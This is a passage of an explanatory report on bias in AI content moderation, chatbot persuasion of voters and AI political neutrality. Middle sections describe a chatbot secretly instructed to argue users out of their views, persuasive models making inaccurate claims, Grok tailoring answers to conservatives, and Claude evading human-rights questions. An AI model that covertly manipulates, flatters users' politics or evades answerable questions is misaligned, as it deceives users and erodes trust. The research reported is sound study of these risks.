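| 0.8 | 5 | 90 | 35 | 52 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 9% (90/1,000) for dialect A and 46% for dialect B. Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrows the gap from 37 percentage points to 16, but makes the filter nine times as likely to flag a harmless post in B as one in A, up from about five times. Whether the filter became fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap or the ratio. The higher threshold also lets through more abuse in both dialects.

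The platform could equalise the false positive rates at 9% with thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The filter would then catch 80 of the abusive posts in A but only 52 of those in B, which leaves B's speakers less protected from abuse in their own dialect. The platform would also have to guess each writer's dialect and apply a different rule to each. No threshold solves the underlying problem, which is that the classifier can't distinguish B's slang from abuse.

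### Speech that filters mistake for abuse

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The other wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. Both also passed toxic tweets as harmless more often when the tweets were in white users' English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of racial bias with all five datasets they tried.

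Part of the problem was in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of how offensive African American English tweets could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters, three-quarters of whom were white, may have been correcting a misreading or trying to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Those classifiers are now old, but commercial filters still made related mistakes when Hartmann and colleagues tested five of them in 2024. The filters often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too many posts that reclaimed slurs or argued against hate speech, and missed too much hate that contained no obvious slur. In one test, Google's general text filter marked 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

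Some of these errors came from the threshold for flagging. On a set of mostly machine-written sentences, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences.

Language models built for moderation haven't solved the problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless posts that resemble hate. PolyGuard, one of the newer models, missed less than 1% of the hateful statements in English but flagged 61% of the harmless posts. These posts are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on everyday posts would be far lower. (Two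 of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, though they didn't test its product.)

The study also shows that a low false positive count alone doesn't mean a filter treats a group well. The smallest language model in the test flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi written in Latin script than in any other language, but it also missed 72% of the hate in that language, more than in any other.

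### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to investigate. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and had probably left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta made both kinds of mistake in both languages, and content that incited violence against Israelis also stayed up.

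BSR found no sign that Meta meant to harm either side, and traced much of the difference to ordinary decisions about staff and software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because reviewers who didn't know the dialect well had labeled its training data. In one case, a contractor hid #AlAqsa, a hashtag that names one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group.

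Human Rights Watch (2022) and other rights groups welcomed BSR's review but still described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". Meta agreed to carry out 10 of the review's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, according to Lawfare.

### Unequal protection from insults

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested whether the filter OpenAI used with ChatGPT treated insults differently depending on their target. He put 356 negative adjectives into 19 sentence templates and changed only the group being insulted. The filter was much more likely to flag an insult to women than the same insult to men. It also flagged insults to liberals more often than insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats more often than insults to Republicans.

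The filter mostly favoured groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but it gave little protection to old people, poor people or people with little education. OpenAI has since replaced that version, so the test shows how a filter can go wrong, not how ChatGPT behaves today.

Facebook deliberately introduced a difference of this kind. Its filters had followed "race-blind" practices, as Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) call them in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. According to The Independent, "White people are stupid" received the same severity score as an antisemitic slur. Dwoskin and colleagues report that, in practice, Facebook was more vigilant about slurs against white users and deleted innocuous posts by people of colour.

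In 2020 Facebook started giving priority to removing slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and multiracial people. It still banned attacks on white people, men and Americans, but its software treated such attacks as "low-sensitivity" and deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. A spokeswoman told Courthouse News that hate speech against underrepresented groups "can be the most harmful".

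The disagreement is partly about what fairness means. Facebook became less fair if fairness means treating the same sentence the same way whoever it insults, but fairer if it means concentrating on the insults that do the most damage. The earlier system also deleted innocuous posts, which was a fault on either view, and Facebook could have fixed that without treating insults to men more leniently. Politics also seems to have affected how far the company would go. In a later story, Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg report a prediction in an internal document that "conservative partners" would object to researchers' proposed fix for the biased algorithm.

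### Seven systems and 125 groups

How well users are protected from hate speech also depends on which filter a platform uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the dedicated filters from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built 7,668 hateful sentences about each of 125 groups by combining "all" or "some", the group's name, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Only the name differed between groups.

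Average scores for this hateful material ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's filter. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because each company uses its own scale. OpenAI's filter appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629. But the gap between these two filters also varied by group. Hate towards "woke people" averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's filter and 0.94 on Mistral's, while hate towards Christians averaged 0.81 and 0.97.

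Across all seven systems, scores averaged 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.74 for religion, but 0.56 for political ideology and for education. Fasching and Lelkes included slurs among the names for some groups, which probably raised some of these averages, but the order still suggests that filters mostly follow the usual lists of protected characteristics, which include race and religion but often leave out politics. That would explain why OpenAI's filter scored hate towards Christians about twice as high as hate towards "woke people", a difference that is hard to attribute to left-wing bias. It wouldn't explain why the earlier filter protected women more than men, since both groups are defined by sex.

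A filter that applies the same threshold to every group can still treat groups unequally, because its scores may already be biased. The general language models didn't apply a consistent threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classed almost any sentence containing the most severe anti-Black slur as hate, whatever score it gave the sentence.

The systems also scored praise differently. Mistral's filter gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Some people would want a platform to remove praise for the Klan, but a filter that reacts to the name alone would also remove a historian's post about it. All the sentences were artificial and in English, and several of the models have since been replaced, so the study is better evidence that companies' filters differ than of how each one works today.

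### Do some groups break the rules more often?

A gap in removal rates between two groups is not enough to show bias, because one group may break the rules more often. If 4% of one group's posts break a rule and 2% of another's do, a perfect filter will remove twice as large a share of the first group's posts.

This objection has some force against the Meta review. BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so it couldn't say how large a gap to expect. It also thought Palestinians were more likely to break Meta's rule against praising terrorist organisations, because Hamas governed Gaza and the rule made no exception for praising its work as a government. That helps explain the gap, but it is also a problem with the rule, much as a neutral hiring rule can count as discrimination under American employment law if it disproportionately excludes one group.

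The objection is weaker against the dialect research. A false positive rate counts only harmless posts, so a group can't raise its rate just by posting more abuse. But it could have more borderline posts, which are harder to classify. Sap and colleagues also reported that, in a large unlabelled collection, classifiers marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as other tweets. That result is less reliable because they assumed, without testing, that neither dialect was more toxic on average.

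Rozado tested the filters with sentences that differed only in the group named, as did Fasching and Lelkes, so unequal rule-breaking can't explain their results. But these tests concern the people a post insults, not the people who write it, so they don't establish that platforms remove conservatives' posts unfairly. They do suggest how that could happen. If conservatives more often criticise the groups that a filter protects most, it will remove more of their posts than it would if it protected every group equally.

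Removals are also a poor measure of which groups break hate speech rules. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. Hateful tweets were removed only slightly more often than other tweets, and the difference may have been due to chance.

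### Meta's change of course

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech worldwide. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, told Fox News that the old rules were "too restrictive" on immigration, transgender issues and gender. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Meta say good riddance to fact-checking* (2025) reports that the new rules specifically allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta also stopped using automated systems to look for every kind of violation. It now concentrates them on serious problems such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

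Free speech groups were divided over Meta's changes. Two days after the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) welcomed the prospect of fewer automated mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ content, and hoped that Meta would loosen restrictions on everyone's speech, not only on contested topics in US politics. Index on Censorship (*Will Meta's changes to content moderation work?*, 2025) questioned whether the changes would help free expression, and thought Meta was also trying to win the trust of the incoming Trump administration.

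Other critics expected harm to the groups that hate speech targets. Some pointed to Myanmar, where Meta has admitted doing too little to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, was more worried about the weaker rules on harmful content than about the end of fact-checking, according to Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites ‘Recent Elections’*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta might stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas.

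Meta's own figures are more reassuring. In its first report after the change, Meta said that mistakes had halved while rule-breaking content stayed about as common in most areas. But violent content and bullying and harassment increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By mid-2025, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. Some categories rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed largely to changes in reviewer training that affected how samples were labelled, according to The Post Millennial.

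These figures can't settle the argument about hate speech. A platform that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrong removals even if its judgement doesn't improve. Once Meta allows people to call gay users mentally ill, those posts no longer count as violations, so its measure of rule-breaking can stay flat while gay users see more insults.

By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate later reported a fourfold increase in threats and hate speech. The researchers attributed it partly to Meta's looser policies and partly to greater exposure to political content, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The Center campaigns for stricter moderation. It also doesn't use Meta's definition of a violation, so the two sets of figures may not conflict.

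Meta's newer measure of precision, the share of its enforcement actions that are correct, is harder to improve just by removing less. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. These are worldwide averages across all of Meta's rules, so they don't show whether Arabic speakers or gay users are subject to more than their share of the mistakes.

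### Language models as moderators

Meta is replacing some of its older filters with more advanced AI, which it began to deploy for enforcement in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It already used language models to remove posts from human moderators' queues when it was confident that the posts broke no rule.

Language models understand context better than older classifiers, but hate is so rare that even a good filter makes many mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Suppose that a filter catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tweets, it would catch 261 of the 290 hateful ones and flag 997 others, so

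261 / (261 + 997) ≈ 21%

of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on real tweets, it caught most of the hate but most of what it flagged was not hateful. None of the other classifiers found most of the hate without flagging a lot of harmless tweets either.

Those other classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so human moderators who started there could find a lot of hate. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a platform like Twitter could prevent 80% of users' exposure to English-language hate this way for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. Doing so for all eight languages they studied would cost 7.9%. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. That is reasonable for English but less convincing for Arabic, which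 would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results.

More capable models may widen the gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a model gave a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless look-alike, where guessing would give 50%. When they moved from the smallest language model to a larger one in the same family, the average rose from 65% to 81% in nine languages, but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and it stayed at 54% in Hindi written in Latin script.

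A language model's political lean may also affect its moderation decisions. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that Gianluca Demartini and colleagues found that models' moderation decisions reflect ideological biases that can disproportionately affect certain groups. Human moderators have political opinions too, but a platform employs many of them, so their biases may partly cancel out, unlike those of a single model.

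Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If the measuring system misses the same kinds of posts that the moderation filter misses, such as insults in Palestinian Arabic, the statistics will not count those posts.

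## Whether a slanted model changes what people think

A political lean in a chatbot matters more if it changes users' minds. In short experiments, models that researchers instructed to persuade have changed people's opinions substantially. A chatbot that covertly tried to persuade people during eight weeks of ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

### How the experiments work

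Participants usually say how far they agree with a political statement, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model for a few minutes and answer again. A randomly chosen control group chats with a neutral model or about something unrelated. If the control group averages 50 afterwards and the other participants average 58, the effect is 8 points. The control group matters because answers can change between surveys even if nobody tries to persuade people. Instead of points, some studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

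### Models told to persuade

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The typical effect was 9.4 points out of 100, or 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the model at the start. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed.

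The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or apparent facts. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the user's attitudes, age or party never added more than one point, which is some reassurance to people worried about personalised propaganda. But the models also became less accurate when they made more claims. When one version of GPT-4o had been told to provide information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims didn't seem to be persuasive in themselves, since a Llama model that the researchers told to make things up said more false things but was no more persuasive.

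In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to brief conversations with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. According to the abstract, these conversations changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do.

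In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims (Nature Asia, 2025), even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". A model may repeat the claims that a candidate's supporters make most often, whether or not they are true.

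Newer models are at least as capable of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), models argued against participants' views on the minimum wage or on college fees for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

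These results apply most directly to someone who sets out to persuade voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) reports that campaigns already use chatbots to talk with voters. The results apply much less to a chatbot that leans left but is only answering a question.

### Models that lean without being told to persuade

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that situation. The researchers gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, and didn't mention that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

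Participants also played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 after talking to the liberal model. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or equality. The slant in deployed chatbots also lies largely in what their answers emphasise.

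On the topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral model moved members of both parties to the left. GPT-3.5's own political lean may have caused this. But one of those topics was the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, which many people may like as soon as they learn what it does. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

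The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues as evidence that conversations with chatbots may sway voters. Most other experiments, including Fisher's, test a slant that the researchers added, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a current product's unprompted lean.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test so far, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally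 into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the survey had been a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion by 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

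Hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Even among people who had at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

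A smaller experiment within the study may be more informative about slanted answers. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as open persuasion about basic income. So a slanted answer can affect opinions when users bring up the subject themselves, although in this case the researchers had added the slant and paid the users to ask.

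Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through a political argument. This reasoning is convincing if a company wants to push one policy in secret, but less so if a model has a general lean, which can affect answers on many subjects over several years. The researchers point out that a general lean would also be easier to detect, because auditors would have more answers to check.

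### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades, but not all of it:

| Study | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36–42% |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | More than a month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues (social media) | Three weeks | About 60% |

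Velez and colleagues surveyed users every week and found no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion grew, so repeated exposure may not make up for this fading.

### Do warnings help?

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model noticed the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as it did everyone else. People who said they knew more than average about AI changed their views slightly less on some questions. Neither result is firm, because the researchers couldn't randomly choose who would notice the bias or know about AI, and the groups were small.

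Two newer studies cited by Velez and colleagues are more encouraging. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report that models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. Orchinik and Rand (2026) report that a brief lesson about AI helps protect people from political persuasion.

But people can be persuaded even when they know a model is trying to persuade them. Lin's participants knew that the model would try. Users in the basic income study could also tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and it still moved them by 21 points.

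Users' ability to notice manipulation may also protect the public by making manipulation bad for business. Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the study, but they were paid to use it.

### How many people ask AI about elections

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 American adults surveyed in October 2026 were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a much higher figure, 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and says the answer depends on how you ask.

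Surveys differ in their respondents, their definition of election information, and whether they measure actual or planned use. For example, in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said in May that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use for news of any kind at 11%, up from 6% in 2024.

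AI summaries in search results also make it harder to measure how many people get election information from AI. About 65% of Americans see these summaries at least sometimes, and 62% of the voters in Caucus AI's survey planned to use Google to learn about candidates. Someone who reads a summary about a candidate has received election information from AI, but may report only having searched for it. Counting such summaries could easily produce a much higher figure than asking only about chatbots.

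Company data give much smaller numbers because they count conversations instead of people. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A survey would count someone who asked about the election in one of 200 conversations as a user, but only 0.5% of that person's conversations would be about the election. Broader definitions of politics give higher shares. Bode and Groome report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that 5–18% of queries in two datasets were political, and that most asked for facts.

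### From one user to an electorate

A rough calculation shows how an effect on individuals might change an election. It makes these assumptions:

- A million people vote, and there are two candidates.
- Chatbot users are evenly split between the candidates.
- Every chatbot favours the same candidate, and only the other candidate's supporters can switch.
- Persuasion changes votes for a candidate as much as it changed support for basic income in the study by Velez and colleagues.
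- A third of the effect of an open conversation survives until election day. Hidden persuasion continues until then, so none of its effect fades.
- Turnout doesn't change, and nothing else pushes voters back.

The number of votes that switch is then

voters × share reached × ½ × effect × share of effect that lasts.

The ½ is there because half the users already support the favoured candidate. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

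| Case | Voters reached | Effect | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion of all chatbot users | 50% | 1 point | 2,500 | 0.5 points |
| Open persuasion of people who ask about the election (low estimate) | 8% | 21 points | 2,800 | 0.56 points |
| Open persuasion of people who ask about the election (high estimate) | 40% | 21 points | 14,000 | 2.8 points |

The 50% in the top row is roughly the share of American adults who use chatbots for any purpose. Half a point would decide only a very close race, but given the margin of error around the 1-point effect, hidden persuasion could change the margin by as much as 1.9 points or not at all. Today's general chatbots rarely engage in the open persuasion described in the other cases, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in Princeton's audit.

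### Why the real effect may be smaller

The calculation probably overstates the effect of a political lean. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Voters also have other sources, and in Caucus AI's survey, 68% planned to rely on news articles and 62% on friends, family or colleagues. Among undecided voters, who might be the easiest to sway, 9% planned to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

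People also tend to choose sources they already agree with. When people in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning one, so self-selection wouldn't remove its influence on them.

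Chatbots also often adapt their answers to the user's politics. If a model moves Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, the effects on the vote largely cancel out, although both groups may become more certain. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may end up "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world" (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). The effects wouldn't cancel out if a model adapted to only one side. Timoneda found that Grok accommodated conservatives but not liberals on abortion, and did the same on gun control, even though the user had revealed no view on that subject.

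A model that follows the user's politics can still affect which candidate wins within a party. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic voting advice in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. A test that measures only left or right slant would miss advice like this.

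The sceptical case is weakest for minor elections. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for contests that get little news coverage. These voters have few other sources to check a slanted answer against, and they may know as little about the candidates as Fisher's participants knew about covenant marriage.

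## Whether an AI system can be neutral about values

The persuasion experiments compared slanted chatbots with "neutral" ones, but people who call for neutral AI use the word in at least five senses. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

### Five answers to one question

Neutrality can mean:

- equal effort for each side
- the midpoint of public opinion
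- silence on contested matters
- fidelity to the evidence
- deference to the user

Suppose an American asks a chatbot whether immigrants commit more crime than people born in the United States. A chatbot faithful to the evidence would answer that they probably commit less. The Cato Institute estimated that in 2024 the incarceration rate per 100,000 people aged 18 to 54 was 1,195 for native-born Americans, 674 for illegal immigrants and 303 for legal immigrants. Cato had to infer legal status because the census data don't record it. Other assumptions raised the rate for illegal immigrants to as much as 957, still below the native-born rate. *The mythical tie between immigration and crime*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that immigrants have been less likely to be incarcerated than the US-born since 1960.

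A Swedish user should get a different answer. Sweden's crime-prevention council (Brå, 2026) concludes that mid-2010s migration raised crime in European countries that took in many asylum seekers for their size, though by an uncertain amount.

Cato cites a poll in which 47% of Americans said that immigrants increase crime and 5% said that they reduce it, so a model at the midpoint of American opinion would answer somewhere between "more crime" and "no effect". Public opinion also changes. In Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, the share of Americans who want less immigration falls from 55% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. A model that matched the public in 2024 would now look restrictive if its answers had stayed the same.

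A model that tried to be neutral by declining to answer would leave users with whatever they already believed. One that deferred to users would agree with someone who was sure that immigrants cause crime, and with someone else who was sure they don't. A model that put equal effort into both sides would write an equally good essay for either on request, but it's unclear how it should answer a plain question when one side has better evidence.

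Much of this conflict disappears if the standard depends on the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes such rules: a model should argue one side when asked to, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a question about what someone "should" do. The difficulty is deciding which kind of question is being asked. Cato uses its figures to advise federal officials to stop pressing "sanctuary cities" to help with immigration enforcement. A reader could accept every figure and still want the law enforced for its own sake, so a model that presented this advice as a finding would be taking a side.

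### Neutrality as equal approval

A sixth definition relies on readers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call an answer neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it equally, and as much as possible. They first keep only the answers on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those they choose the answer with the smallest gap,

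|s₁ − s₂|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. The "balanced" answers gave each side one short paragraph. These are some of the averages:

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
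| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers divided the two sides as little as the balanced answers did, but both sides liked them less. Without the first step, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as neutral.

The balanced answer ranked as the most neutral on 60% of the issues. People approved of it less than an answer on their own side, but the average drop was under 10%, so a company may not lose many users by giving balanced answers. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

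Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values and left out disputes about facts. They expect that having to satisfy both sides would also encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this. On immigrants and crime, the answer both sides liked best could easily be vague about the figures.

### Why perfect neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why no model can be fully neutral. A moderate view is still a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully check for neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. There are also technical obstacles, since training data and human raters have biases,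 and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular case.

The philosopher John Rawls made a related point about the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and considered neutral effects "undoubtedly impossible". For example, a school that teaches children about many ways of life makes some of them more popular, even if no teacher intends it.

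Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote another philosopher, Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four concern single answers, the next three a whole model and the last the market:

| Approximation | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Refuse political questions | Withholds useful information, such as what rights a minority has |
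| Give related facts without answering | Frustrates users, and a fact can sound like an endorsement |
| Present every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Label slanted answers as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| Give every user the same answer | Rules out useful personalisation |
| Mirror each user's politics | Reinforces what users already believe |
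| Publish the model's leanings | Leaves the leanings in place |
| Encourage many models with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

The fact that perfect neutrality is impossible does little to weaken the case for more neutrality. No judge is perfectly impartial, but judges still shouldn't try their own relatives. Most arguments that neutrality is impossible also apply to only some kinds of it. If moderation is a political position, taking the midpoint of opinion isn't neutral, and if inaction helps the stronger side, staying silent isn't neutral either. Neither point justifies an AI system writing a worse essay for one party's voters than for the other's.

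But the argument does undermine promises of "neutral AI" that don't specify which kind of neutrality they mean, including promises in government contracts. Training a model to refuse more political questions makes it more neutral if neutrality means silence, but less neutral if it means equal effort.

### False balance

A model that gives both sides equal space can mislead people if the evidence is one-sided. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this false balance. Its example is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thinks it is fine for others to keep questioning it. False balance often comes from a sincere wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit. A tobacco executive once called doubt "the best means of competing with the body of fact". Fact-checking doesn't fully solve the problem, because a false claim can sway people even when it appears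 with a correction.

Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". The rule works well for Obama's birthplace. The question about crime is harder because the evidence is fairly clear for one country and one measure, and less clear for others. A good answer would give the American figures plainly, say that incarceration is an imperfect measure of crime, and not extend the conclusion to Sweden, without needing a paragraph for each side.

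Answers to moral questions can't be checked against data such as incarceration rates. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, and decided that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, instead presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. People who regard human rights as settled would call that false balance, but those who regard the Declaration as one tradition's view would call it fair and object to the researchers' standard.

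### Whose values models express

That objection concerns liberalism in the wider sense of individual rights and tolerance. The main evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics since the 1980s. Researchers use ten of its items, such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, to place countries on a map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the map's two axes as running from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

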